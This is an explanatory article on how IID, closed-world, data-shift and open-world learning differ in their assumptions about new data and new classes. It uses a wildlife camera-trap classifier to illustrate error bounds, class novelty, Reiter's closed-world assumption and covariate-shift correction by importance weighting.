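# Closed-world, data-shift and open-world learning: what each assumes about new data and new classes

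## What does a model assume when its data are independent and identically distributed?

Closed-world learning, learning with data shift and open-world learning make different assumptions about the data a machine-learning model will receive after training. Closed-world learning covers every method that assumes no new classes will appear. Learning with data shift handles certain changes in the data, provided the classes stay the same. Open-world learning aims to detect unfamiliar inputs, including those from new classes, and to add a new class once someone has labelled examples of it. Most of the theory starts from a stricter assumption, that training data and later data are independent and identically distributed (IID), and all three approaches are easiest to understand by comparison with it. Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution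 Shift*, describe IID data as the primary assumption of any machine-learning model.

### A classifier and its error

In supervised classification, people supply examples with the right answers, and a training algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces those answers. Suppose that ecologists hang motion-triggered cameras in a forest and sort the pictures by hand into deer, fox and boar. Each picture is an input, x, and the word the ecologists assign to it is its label, y. The algorithm searches for a function f, the classifier, that maps each picture to one of the three words and matches the ecologists' labels as often as possible. The ecologists want to use the classifier on pictures the cameras will take next year, so they train it on one part of their collection, the training set, and keep the rest as a test set.

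Any statement about next year's pictures needs some description of where pictures come from. The theory uses a joint distribution, P(x, y), which gives the probability of every combination of picture x and label y. It can be written as P(y)P(x | y), where P(y) is how common each animal is and P(x | y) describes what pictures of that animal look like. It can also be written as P(x)P(y | x), where P(x) describes which pictures turn up and P(y | x) is the probability of each animal given the picture. Nobody could write P(x, y) down for a real forest, since it summarises the combined effect of the trees, the weather, the camera model and the habits of the boar.

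The quantity of interest is the risk, or expected error: the probability that f mislabels a fresh picture from P.

R(f) = P( f(x) ≠ y )

The ecologists can measure the empirical risk, R̂(f), which is the share of mistakes f makes on n pictures they have already labelled. Both definitions extend to losses that count some mistakes as worse than others, but counting all mistakes equally is enough here. How useful a test set is depends on how much R̂(f) can differ from R(f).

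### Independence and identical distribution

Under the IID assumption, all labelled pictures, in both training and testing, are drawn independently of one another and from the same distribution P. Pictures from wildlife cameras violate these two conditions for different reasons.

Independence means that once P is known, one picture gives no further information about the next, as with rolls of a die. Camera-trap pictures are not independent. The cameras in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) take up to five frames, about one a second, each time something triggers them. A boar that stops in front of the lens produces five nearly identical pictures, and a classifier that misclassifies one will probably misclassify the others.

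The damage is worst when a burst is split between the training and test sets. If the ecologists shuffle single pictures at random, three frames of that boar may end up in the training set and two in the test set, and the classifier can get those two right just because they resemble the other three. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, tried to prevent this when building a classifier for British wildlife. The procedure linked any two images that shared a capture identifier or scored as nearly identical on automatic similarity measures, then kept each linked group on one side of the split. The 48,364 images formed 27,357 groups. Even so, when Fergus took images from a separate citizen-science archive for a further test, 1,039 of the 21,640 candidates were exact copies of images already in the project's own collection.

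Leaks of this kind are common in benchmarks too. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examined the UCR archive, a standard collection of 128 time-series datasets, and found 41 in which the test set is not independent of the training set. In 17 of these, the test set contains exact copies of training series. In the PowerCons dataset, copies make up 37% of the test set. The other 24 have a subtler fault. For example, one dataset of hand movements should measure whether a classifier can recognise the grasps of new people, but the same five people appear in both the training and test sets.

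The data are no longer identically distributed when the ecologists move the cameras to another forest. The pictures there may be independent of one another, but they come from a different distribution, Q, with other backgrounds, other light and perhaps another mix of animals. Beery and colleagues measured the effect of new locations using cameras in the American Southwest. Their classifier mislabelled 19.06% of animal pictures from locations it had trained on and 41.04% from new ones, although the overall mix of species was similar. For the familiar locations, they trained on even days and tested on odd ones, because a split at a single date would have brought in seasonal changes in vegetation and species. The distribution can also change when a camera stays in place. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026)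 found marked changes over time in both backgrounds and animals at fixed sites.

### What the assumption buys

Take a finished classifier and a test set that played no part in making it. On each test picture f is either right or wrong, and under the IID assumption the n outcomes behave like n tosses of one biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability R(f). Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how far the measured share of wrong answers can fall from that probability:

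P( |R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Set the right-hand side equal to δ, the chance of error one is willing to accept, and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ, measured and true error then differ by at most

t = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For 10,000 test pictures and δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.000184, whose square root is 0.0136. If the classifier mislabels 8% of the test pictures, the ecologists can put its true error between about 6.6% and 9.4% with 95% confidence. This means that if they collected many test sets in the same way, at most one in twenty would give a measured error more than 1.36 percentage points from the true error.

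The margin depends only on n and δ, not on the size of the classifier, the difficulty of the pictures or the shape of P. Halving it takes four times as many pictures. A thousand pictures give a margin of 4.3 percentage points, and a margin of 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.8 million.

The n in the formula counts independent draws, so it is smaller than the number of pictures when they come in bursts. Suppose the 10,000 test pictures are 2,000 bursts of five, and the classifier is right or wrong on each burst as a whole. Then n is 2,000 and the margin is 3.0 points. Fergus shows the same effect in real data, with 1,850 images on which one version of the classifier was 90.5% accurate. Treating every image as independent would give a 95% interval of roughly 89.2% to 91.8%. Fergus instead resampled whole sequences of images, which gave 88.7% to 92.2%, and all of each contributor's images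 together, as a stand-in for resampling sites, which gave 86.8% to 93.2%.

This can change a conclusion. On a larger set of 20,212 images, two classifiers differed by 0.8 points. A test that treats images as independent gives a p-value (the chance of so large a difference if the two were equally good) below 0.001, which would be strong evidence of a difference. Resampling by sequence raises the p-value to 0.02, and resampling by contributor raises it to 0.53, which leaves no good evidence of a difference.

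So far f was fixed before anyone looked at the test pictures. The error on the training set is a less reliable guide to the risk, because the algorithm picked f for doing well on that set. A classifier could memorise every training picture and answer "deer" to anything else. Its training error would be zero, but its risk would be the share of foxes and boar in the forest. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) explains why the argument from Hoeffding's inequality fails here. For any one classifier, samples that are misleading about its error are rare. But different classifiers have different misleading samples, and training may well choose a classifier for which the training set is one of them.

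The remedy is to ask for more: a sample that is representative for every candidate classifier at once, which theorists call uniform convergence. With N candidates, it is enough to allow each of them a failure probability of δ/N, and the margin becomes

t = √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) )

The margin grows slowly with N because it depends on N only through a logarithm. With 10,000 pictures, it is 2.3 points for a thousand candidates and 3.0 for a million. The same formula also applies to test error in the common practice of trying many versions of a classifier on one test set and reporting the best.

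Most useful families of classifiers are infinite, so counting their members does not work. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaced the count with a measure of flexibility, now called the VC dimension. For a two-class problem, it is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite, the number of different labellings the family can produce on n inputs grows only like a power of n, while the number of possible labellings doubles with each input. The logarithm of the number the family can produce is then small compared with n, so the margin again goes to zero as the data grow.

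In *A Theory of the Learnable*, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant (1984) asked which concepts a machine can learn from examples in a reasonable number of steps. In the framework that grew out of this paper, known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, an algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a rule whose error is within a chosen ε of the best available. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, recall the theorem that if a family of rules contains a perfect one, PAC learning is possible exactly when the family's VC dimension is finite.

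Theorists call PAC learning distribution-free because its guarantee holds for any distribution P, so the ecologists need not know anything about P. But the guarantee does not hold if P differs between training and use.

For modern neural networks, the classical theory of training error offers little assurance about performance on new data, even when the data are IID. Nagarajan recounts a 2017 experiment in which researchers gave every training image in a standard collection a random label. The network still fitted them all, so it had enough capacity to memorise noise, and a bound based on capacity alone gives no useful guarantee. The same network, trained in the same way on the true labels, does well on new images. Nagarajan proves that in some settings no bound based on uniform convergence can explain this. This is a puzzle for theorists, but the ecologists are not much worse off, because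 the guarantee from a held-out test set depends entirely on the test pictures being IID draws from the distribution that matters, not on the network's capacity.

### Where the guarantee stops

Hoeffding's inequality relates the error on a sample from P to the expected error under P. It doesn't cover the error in the second forest, where the pictures come from Q. Collecting more test pictures in the first forest therefore narrows the margin around the error for that forest, but doesn't show how large the error is in the second.

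Test accuracy in one forest is evidence about accuracy in another only if we assume something about how the two distributions relate. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives a case in which photographs of cats and dogs stay exactly the same but every label flips. A classifier that was wrong 5% of the time is now wrong 95% of the time, and no number of unlabelled photographs would reveal the change. Nobody expects this to happen with real animals, but ruling it out already requires an assumption, for instance that a given picture shows the same animal in either place. Methods for handling data shift differ mainly in which assumption they make about how the distributions relate.

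Less contrived cases can do nearly as much harm, because risk is an average weighted by P. If 90% of the pictures from the first forest show deer, 8% fox and 2% boar, a classifier that calls every boar a deer but makes no other mistakes has a risk of 2%. A test on 10,000 independent pictures from that forest will correctly give a figure very close to this. In a forest where 60% of the pictures show boar, the same classifier is wrong 60% of the time.

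The first test set included boar, so checking the errors for each class would have exposed the weakness. That check cannot help with badgers if they live in the second forest but not the first. Badgers then have probability zero under P, so no test set from the first forest will contain one, however large it is. The classifier will mislabel every badger, because it can only choose among three labels and none of them is correct for a badger.

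## What do closed-world, data-shift and open-world learning each assume?

An animal classifier's IID assumption fails if a forest has more boar than the training data did, or if it has badgers and the training data had none, but only the badgers need a label that the classifier lacks. Liu, Robertson and colleagues based their definitions on this difference in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021). They wanted AI systems that keep learning after deployment, and their definitions approach that goal in steps that they consider increasingly close to real conditions.

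They define closed-world learning as any learning that makes the closed-world assumption, which is that no novel classes appear in testing or deployment. A class is known if the training data contain labelled examples of it, and novel otherwise. Other kinds of data shift, which are differences between training and deployment in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, may still occur. The table gives the remaining definitions and adds IID learning for comparison.

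| Paradigm | May the distribution shift? | May novel classes appear? | What must the learner do? | Who starts an update? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID learning | No | No | Classify new inputs from the training distribution | Engineers |
| Closed-world learning | Yes, if no new class appears | No | Classify inputs into the known classes | Engineers |
| Learning with data shift | Yes, in certain ways | No | Cope with those particular changes | Engineers |
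| Open-world learning | Yes | Yes | Detect shifted and novel inputs, and learn novel classes once people have labelled them | Engineers |
| Self-initiated open-world learning | Yes | Yes | The same, but learn each new class incrementally, without retraining on the old ones | The system itself |

Liu and colleagues say who starts an update only for the two open-world rows. The entry "Engineers" in the other rows is inferred from their remark that, under existing paradigms, a deployed model learns nothing more until engineers update or retrain it.

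IID learning fits the wildlife cameras if they stay in place and the ecologists want to sort next week's pictures, taken in the same season and with the same animals present. If the ecologists move the cameras to a second forest that has only deer, fox and boar, the closed-world assumption still holds. The definition doesn't require accuracy, so a classifier that nobody prepared for the move is still a closed-world learner there, though it may do badly. Learning with data shift begins when the ecologists adjust for the move, for instance by correcting the classifier for the larger share of boar.

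Now suppose badgers live in the second forest. An open-world learner should go on sorting deer, fox and boar, and set the badger pictures aside as unfamiliar. The ecologists label them, and an engineer retrains the classifier with four classes. A self-initiated learner would start the labelling and retraining itself, without waiting for an engineer to decide that an update is due. Once it had enough unfamiliar pictures, it would ask a ranger to name the animal, then add "badger" to its classes without retraining on the other three.

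The last row requires a system both to start its own updates and to learn incrementally, but a system can do one without the other. *General Supervised Learning Framework for Open World Classification* (Bhavaraju, Basiri and Nicholson, 2026) describes a system that groups unfamiliar inputs into new classes and updates its classifier without human intervention. It therefore starts its own updates, but it carries them out by adding the new classes to the training set and retraining the classifier. This is not the incremental learning that Liu and colleagues require, so the system fits neither open-world row exactly.

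### How the paradigms nest

Write Y_tr for the set of classes with labelled training examples and Y_te for the set of classes that turn up later. The closed-world assumption is then

Y_te ⊆ Y_tr

The IID assumption is much stronger. It requires the whole distribution to stay the same, P_te(x, y) = P_tr(x, y), and the examples to be independent. If the distributions are equal, a class that has probability zero in training also has probability zero later, so no new class can arrive. IID learning is therefore the strictest case of closed-world learning. Learning with data shift covers the closed-world cases where P_te ≠ P_tr. Open-world learning drops the condition on Y_te.

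This nesting has a small gap, because Liu and colleagues define known classes by the examples in the training set, and a training set is finite. Suppose that one picture in 10,000 from the first forest shows a badger. A training set of 10,000 independent pictures will contain no badger with probability (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. The badger is then a novel class, although the forest has not changed and the IID assumption holds perfectly. Mislabelling every badger adds only a hundredth of a percentage point to the expected error, but it would be a serious failure for an ecologist who set up the cameras to find rare animals.

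A method that works under a weak assumption also works under any stricter one, but the closed-world assumption alone is too weak to support any guarantee about accuracy. It holds even if every cat and dog label flips, since the same two classes appear before and after. The definition of learning with data shift therefore covers only certain types of shift.

The tasks nest less neatly than the assumptions. A method for data shift has to cope with certain changes, whereas an open-world learner, by definition, has to detect them. An open-world learner could meet its definition by flagging every boar in unfamiliar light, but it would then be less useful in the second forest than a classifier that simply recognised the boar. Liu and colleagues leave updating a model for data shift out of their account of open-world learning, reasoning that a system able to deal with novel classes will find other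 shifts relatively easy. The flipped labels are a counterexample, because the photographs are exactly as familiar as before and a novelty detector would not pick up the change.

The scheme also doesn't cover dependence between examples. Liu and colleagues equate data that are not IID with data shift, and *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) likewise treats the IID assumption as holding whenever the training and test distributions are equal. Both consider whether examples are identically distributed but not whether they are independent. Bursts of near-identical frames can occur in any setting in the table, and they matter especially for open-world learning. One badger that lingers at a camera produces several very similar, unfamiliar pictures, and a system that creates a class after a certain number of similar pictures could mistake this single visit for good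 evidence of a new species.

### The world and the task

"Closed world" describes the data that a classifier will meet, while "open-world learning" describes a task for the learner. Liu and colleagues' definitions mix the two. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, 2020) keeps them apart by defining streams of data separately from the agents that act on them. The paper comes from Terrance Boult's laboratory at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, which gave open-world learning its first formal definition.

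A closed-set stream contains only classes that the agent knew before deployment, though the pictures of them may be new. An open-world stream can contain any class that exists at the time. Jafarzadeh and colleagues add an intermediate case, the out-of-label stream, which can contain any class that existed before deployment, including those that nobody had labelled. This stream could include badgers that had always lived in the forest but were missing from the training pictures, but not a species that colonises the forest two years after deployment. Liu and colleagues count both as novel, because they define novelty by what the learner has seen, not by when the species arrived.

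Different agents can work on the same open-world stream of pictures. In the terms of Jafarzadeh and colleagues, an open-set recogniser sorts the known animals and puts everything else into a single reject class, but never learns a new class. An open-world learner requests labels for some of the unfamiliar pictures and adds new classes to its list. The choice between them depends on the team's goal as well as on whether the forest is open. For example, a team that only wants to count deer may be content with a classifier that always rejects badgers.

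A learner's assumptions may also not match the world it is used in. A closed-world learner mislabels badgers if the world is open, while an open-world learner sometimes rejects an odd-looking deer unnecessarily if the world is closed. The ecologists can't avoid both mistakes by inspecting their training set, because it doesn't show which classes are missing. Bhavaraju and colleagues observe that people may not know in advance whether a problem is open or closed.

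A closed-world learner remains closed-world even if it can decline difficult pictures. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, warn against confusing open-set recognition with the much older technique of classification with a reject option. A classifier with a reject option withholds its answer when its confidence is low, to avoid mistaking one known class for another, but it still assumes that every input belongs to a known class. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of open-world recognition, summarises the distinction as "uncertain is not unknown". For example, the classifier can decline a blurred picture that could be a fox or a young deer, but if badgers are not among its known classes, it might label one "boar" with high confidence.

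A world can also be more or less open. Researchers in open-set recognition measure this with a quantity they call openness. Geng and colleagues give it as

O = 1 − √( 2|C_TR| / (|C_TR| + |C_TE|) )

where |C_TR| is the number of classes in training and |C_TE| the number in testing, known classes included. With three animals in both, O is 0 and the problem is closed. If testing adds badgers, O is 1 − √(6/7), or 0.07. If it adds ten new species, O is 1 − √(6/16), or 0.39. The measure depends on the number of classes and ignores how common they are, so a forest with one badger a year and a forest full of badgers get the same score. For the ecologists, the share of pictures that show a new animal may matter more.

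### Rival uses of the terms

The second forest is a closed world under Liu and colleagues' definition if it has only deer, fox and boar, and several other authors would agree. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (2023) describes the closed-world setting as one where training and test data have the same classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) and Bhavaraju and colleagues also define it by classes, as do Costache and colleagues, who say a closed-world classifier assumes that every input belongs to a class in its training data.

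Under other definitions, moving to a new forest is enough to break the closed-world assumption. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of methods for noticing unfamiliar inputs, takes the assumption to mean that test data are IID draws from the training distribution. The disagreement has continued, and *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (2026) also defines the closed-world setting by an unchanged distribution.

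Bing Liu, first author of the 2021 definitions, has used the term in both ways. *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems* (Mazumder and Liu, 2022) calls the classical paradigm "closed-world learning" because it makes the IID assumption and ignores knowledge from earlier tasks. The 2021 paper itself is not quite consistent. Its introduction describes the closed-world assumption as meaning that nothing new appears in testing, which would rule out a familiar animal in unfamiliar surroundings, but its formal definition allows that case.

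*Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the closed-world assumption as the belief that the environment is stationary and that the model stays fixed after deployment. Whether the model stays fixed depends on the people who run the classifier, not on the forest. If the ecologists retrained their classifier every month on fresh pictures of the same three animals, they would satisfy the closed-world assumption of Liu and colleagues but break that of Zhu and colleagues. However, Zhu and colleagues' formal definition of the closed-world setting requires only Y_test = Y_train, so it considers only classes, as some other authors' definitions do.

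*Open-environment Machine Learning* (2022) covers the widest range of changes, under the name "open-environment" learning. In a "close-environment" task, the important factors of the learning process stay constant. The article discusses four that may change: the classes, the features that describe each input, the distribution of the data and the objective. For example, replacing ordinary cameras with thermal ones changes the features. The objective changes if a disease outbreak makes missing a boar far more serious than missing a deer, even though the pictures stay the same. The definitions of Liu and colleagues do not include a change of objective.

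*AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022; published in *AI Magazine* in 2023) is a revised version of the 2021 paper. It sets aside covariate shift and the other standard kinds of data shift, because other researchers have studied them at length, and keeps the contrast between classes seen in training and classes not seen. It also distinguishes absolute novelty from contextual novelty. A tiger is an absolute novelty to a system that has never seen one. A deer in a crowded city street is a contextual novelty, because the system knows deer and streets but the combination is very unlikely. Under the 2021 definitions, the deer belongs to a known class, so its unusual setting does not make the world open.

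The strength of a claim that deployed systems violate the closed-world assumption depends on what the assumption refers to. If it refers to an unchanged distribution, the claim is weak, because a new camera or a change of season is enough to make it true. If it refers to a fixed set of classes, the claim is true only when a system encounters a class that was missing from its training data, such as a badger when it was trained only on other animals.

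The meaning of "open world" has also changed. In Bendale and Boult's *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014), a system has to recognise objects from known classes, label others as unknown and, once it has enough labelled examples of the unknown ones, extend its classifier to include them. *BOWL* (2024), which presents such a system, restates the formal definition in plain words. The definition includes a recognition function with a novelty detector and a labelling function, usually a person, that names the unknown inputs. Liu and colleagues' open-world learning keeps these steps and also detects data shift.

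Much of the research called open-world learning stops after detecting unfamiliar inputs. Jafarzadeh and colleagues complain that some papers with "open-world" in their titles never show how to learn a new class, including one from their own laboratory. On their reading, one of the papers they cite deals with open-set recognition and another with out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of deciding whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. They also make the definition stricter by requiring an open-world learner to manage its unknowns, which means holding unfamiliar inputs back until there are enough to form a meaningful group. A system that creates a new class from the first unfamiliar picture would not qualify, since that picture might be noise.

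The term "open-world" is now used in quite different ways. In *Novel Class Discovery*, Troisemaine, Lemaire and colleagues (2023) describe open-world learning methods as labelling the known classes and identifying inputs from unknown ones, generally without sorting the unknown inputs into groups. Bhavaraju and colleagues make that sorting one of the four tasks of open-world classification. Readers therefore can't infer from the term alone whether a system would only reject pictures of badgers or also form a usable badger class.

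### Four kinds of known and unknown classes

"Unknown" is ambiguous too, because we can lack knowledge of a class in several ways. Geng and colleagues distinguish four types, echoing former US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld's remark about "known knowns". They took three from earlier work on open-set recognition and added the "unknown known". Costache and colleagues match each type to a learning problem.

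| Type of class | What the learner has in training | Example for the wildlife cameras | Matching problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Labelled examples of the class | Deer, fox and boar | Standard supervised learning |
| Known unknown | Examples marked only as belonging to none of the classes of interest | Hikers, cars and empty frames | Learning with a background class |
| Unknown known | No examples, but other information such as a description | Badger, described as a low grey animal with a striped face | Zero-shot learning |
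| Unknown unknown | Nothing | An escaped wallaby | Open-set learning |

Adding a background class, also called a garbage or "other" class, keeps the world closed, because "other" becomes one more known class in the terms of Liu and colleagues. If the ecologists put hikers, cars and empty frames into a fourth category and train as before, the classifier learns "other" from those examples. It may then label a badger as a boar, because a badger looks much more like a boar than like a car. For this reason, *Learning and the Unknown* judges a background class insufficient for handling unknown inputs.

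Zero-shot learning goes further by recognising classes from descriptions, so the classifier can name an animal it has never seen in a picture. But Costache and colleagues point out that the list of described classes is still fixed. A description of badgers doesn't help the classifier recognise the wallaby, which isn't on the list. Liu and colleagues count both animals as novel classes because their only criterion is whether a class had labelled examples.

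Papers define the four names differently, as they do "closed world". Suppose the ecologists know that badgers exist but give the classifier neither pictures nor a description of them. Costache and colleagues would call the badger an unknown known, their term for a class that people know exists but have no examples of. Geng and colleagues would call it an unknown unknown, because the training process had no information about it.

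Other surveys define these categories differently. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives test samples from known classes as an example of unknown knowns, so the term would cover next year's deer. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines the unknowns by how the model responds. Unknown inputs are known unknowns if the model cannot predict them confidently, and unknown unknowns if its prediction is generally confident and wrong. Under that definition, the same badger could change category when the classifier is retrained, even without new information about badgers. Geng and colleagues' definition is more useful for stating an assumption because one can apply it before training a model.

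### Where the name comes from

The phrase "closed-world assumption" comes from work on logic and databases. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter introduced it in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977), a report that became a book chapter in 1978. Reiter considered how a system that answers questions by logical deduction should treat facts that its database does not contain. Under the closed-world assumption, the system treats any positive fact it cannot prove as false. For example, if an airline's database has no entry for an Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, the system concludes that this flight does not connect those cities. Under the open-world assumption, the missing entry leaves the matter undecided.

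Reiter illustrates the difference with four teachers, a to d, and three students, A to C. The database records that a teaches A and B, that b teaches B and that c teaches C. If asked who does not teach B, the system can name nobody under the open-world assumption, because the database contains no statement that anyone does not teach B. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is c and d. To get the same answer without that assumption, somebody would have to record all the negative facts. This example has eight of them and four positive ones, and the imbalance is far greater in a real database. The closed-world assumption requires the database to be complete. If the school did not know whether a teaches C, it could not use the assumption, because the system would conclude that a does not teach C.

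Like Reiter's assumption, the closed-world assumption in machine learning treats a list as complete, and both do harm when it is not. Reiter also proves that under the closed-world assumption every minimal answer is definite, so the system never has to answer "A or B" without knowing which. A closed-world classifier likewise always gives an answer, for any image.

But the lists are different. Reiter's database has a fixed set of objects, and the assumption is that the list of facts about them is complete. For a classifier, every picture is a new object, and the list that must be complete is the list of classes. Reiter's open world allows for missing facts about teachers and students already in the database, but not for a new kind of person.

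The errors are also opposite, since an incomplete database leads to a false "no", while an incomplete list of classes leads to a false "yes", such as calling a badger a boar. If a system applied Reiter's rule to a picture of a badger, it would fail to prove that the animal was a deer, a fox or a boar, and would conclude that it was none of them, as an open-set recogniser should. A closed-world classifier answers "boar" because it also assumes that every picture shows a deer, a fox or a boar. Reiter shows that premises of this form can make the closed-world assumption contradict itself. If a database contains "P or Q" but neither P nor Q can be proved from it, the assumption makes both false, which contradicts "P or Q".

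A database is also much easier to correct than a classifier. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* counts the closed-world assumption among several kinds of default reasoning, in which a conclusion stands until new information overturns it. When the airline adds a flight, the new entry overturns the old conclusion that there was no such flight. Adding "badger" to a classifier's list of labels achieves nothing until somebody has collected badger pictures and trained the classifier on them. Missing information is also easier to detect under Reiter's open-world assumption, because the attempt at proof fails. A classifier computes a score for each of its classes from any picture, and that calculation need not fail when the animal is new.

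## What can be done when the data shift but the classes stay the same?

Even if the second forest has only deer, fox and boar, the classifier may make many more mistakes there. Whether the ecologists can correct it depends on what has changed and what they can safely assume has stayed the same. Typically they have labelled pictures from the first forest (the source domain) and unlabelled pictures from the second (the target domain). Domain adaptation means using both to build a classifier for the second forest.

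### Three kinds of shift

In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) listed six rival names for data shift in general and found papers that defined covariate shift in contradictory ways. They base their definitions on the two ways of factoring the joint distribution, P(y | x)P(x) and P(x | y)P(y), and choose between them by the direction of causation. In an X→Y problem, the inputs determine the label. Their example is credit card fraud, where a customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In a Y→X problem, the label determines the inputs, as when a disease causes symptoms. Wildlife pictures are a Y→X problem because the animal in front of the lens determines what the picture looks like.

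Each of the main types of shift changes one factor and leaves the other alone:

- Covariate shift (X→Y problems): P_te(y | x) = P_tr(y | x), but P_te(x) ≠ P_tr(x)
- Prior probability shift (Y→X problems): P_te(x | y) = P_tr(x | y), but P_te(y) ≠ P_tr(y)
- Concept shift in X→Y problems: P_te(x) = P_tr(x), but P_te(y | x) ≠ P_tr(y | x)
- Concept shift in Y→X problems: P_te(y) = P_tr(y), but P_te(x | y) ≠ P_tr(x | y)

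If the second forest has more boar but each species looks the same as before, the change is a prior probability shift. If each species is as common as before but the boar have grown thick winter coats, it is a concept shift. The concluding summary of the 2012 paper gives a formula for prior probability shift that holds P(y | x) fixed, which contradicts the definition in the paper's main text.

Prior probability shift normally changes P(y | x) as well, by Bayes' theorem. A blurred shape that could be a deer or a boar is more likely to be a boar where boar are common. Assuming that P(y | x) is fixed therefore leads to a different correction to the classifier than assuming that P(x | y) is fixed, even with the same pictures.

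Both factors can also change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention this case only for completeness, because they considered it rarer than the others and impossible to solve at the time.

### Where shifts come from

Moreno-Torres and colleagues single out two causes of shift. One is sample selection bias, a flaw in how people collect or label the training data that makes some examples more likely to be included than others. The resulting shift depends on what influences the selection.

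| What decides whether a picture enters the training set | Example | Shift it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | A faulty memory card loses pictures at random | None |
| The input | The ecologists skip dark pictures when labelling | Covariate shift |
| The class | They keep every boar but only one deer in ten | Prior probability shift |
| Input and class together | Volunteers skip a dark picture if it shows a fox | Any of the three, or several at once |

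People often select pictures by class deliberately, because they want enough examples of rare animals. If 90% of the pictures in a forest show deer, 8% fox and 2% boar, keeping only one in ten deer pictures produces a training set with 47% deer, 42% fox and 11% boar. The class proportions then shift as soon as the ecologists use the classifier, even in the forest where they collected the pictures.

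The other cause is a non-stationary environment, one that differs between training and use because time has passed or the place has changed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give the example of a satellite image classifier trained on one season and region and applied to another. Some environments change in response to the classifier. Spammers study what a filter blocks and rewrite their messages to get past it, which can produce any kind of shift.

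### Covariate shift and importance weighting

Suppose that 80% of the training pictures were taken by day and 20% at night. To save batteries, the ecologists then switch most cameras off during the day, and the proportions reverse. The mix of animals and the look of the pictures do not change within either group. Any given picture is as likely to show a fox as before, so P(y | x) is unchanged and only P(x) has shifted. Moreno-Torres and colleagues would not call this "covariate shift", because they reserve the term for X→Y problems, but many other authors define it by the formula alone.

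The classifier mislabels 2% of day pictures and 20% of night pictures. Its expected error on the training distribution is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%. In deployment, its expected error rises to 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.4%, although its error rates on day and night pictures have not changed.

The ecologists can work out the second figure without labelling any new pictures. Write 1[f(x) ≠ y] for a quantity that equals 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right. The deployment error is the average of this quantity under P_te, and multiplying and dividing by P_tr turns it into an average under P_tr:

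R_te(f) = Σ P_te(x, y) 1[f(x) ≠ y] = Σ P_tr(x, y) w(x, y) 1[f(x) ≠ y]

where w(x, y) = P_te(x, y) / P_tr(x, y). Under covariate shift, P(y | x) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, leaving

w(x) = P_te(x) / P_tr(x)

This importance weight does not depend on the labels. Day pictures get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and night pictures 0.8/0.2 = 4, so a mistake on a night picture counts sixteen times as much as one on a day picture. The weighted error on the old test set is 0.8 × 0.25 × 2% + 0.2 × 4 × 20%, which is again 16.4%.

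The same weights can also be used to train the classifier. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) recounts that Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed in 2000 that training should minimise the weighted error instead of the ordinary one. How much this helps depends on the classifier. A very simple one may be unable to do well both by day and by night, and weighting then shifts the trade-off towards accuracy at night. A classifier flexible enough to do well on both does not need this adjustment. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues) explains that if the model is too simple to express the true relation between inputs and labels, covariate shift biases ordinary training, and weighting cancels the bias as the sample grows. It adds that covariate shift is not an issue if the model of P(y | x) is correct.

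In practice nobody knows P_tr(x) or P_te(x) for pictures, so the ecologists must estimate the ratio. One way is to train a second classifier to tell old pictures from new ones. If it gives picture x a probability p(x) of being new, the weight is

w(x) = (n_old / n_new) × p(x) / (1 − p(x))

where n_old and n_new are the numbers of pictures in each group. With 1,000 of each, there are 200 old and 800 new night pictures, so a well-trained classifier gives a night picture a probability of 0.8 and a weight of 4. The probabilities have to be accurate, not merely in the right order. Moreno-Torres and colleagues warn that many algorithms produce probabilities skewed towards 0 or 1, and that a poor estimate can make a classifier worse than no correction would.

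### The price of weighting

Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because a few heavily weighted pictures dominate it. A common rule of thumb gives the number of equally weighted pictures that would be about as informative:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

In the example, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 0.8 × 0.0625 + 0.2 × 16 = 3.25, so the effective sample size is 1/3.25, or about 31%, of the actual size. A test set of 10,000 pictures is equivalent to about 3,100 pictures drawn from the deployment distribution. The rule doesn't account for where the mistakes fall, and it somewhat overestimates the effective sample size here because most of them are among the heavily weighted night pictures. Computing the variance of the weighted error directly gives about 2,200 pictures.

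The same trade-off affects training. Weighting removes a bias but adds variance, so the ordinary classifier may be better when data are limited. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer to accept the bias.

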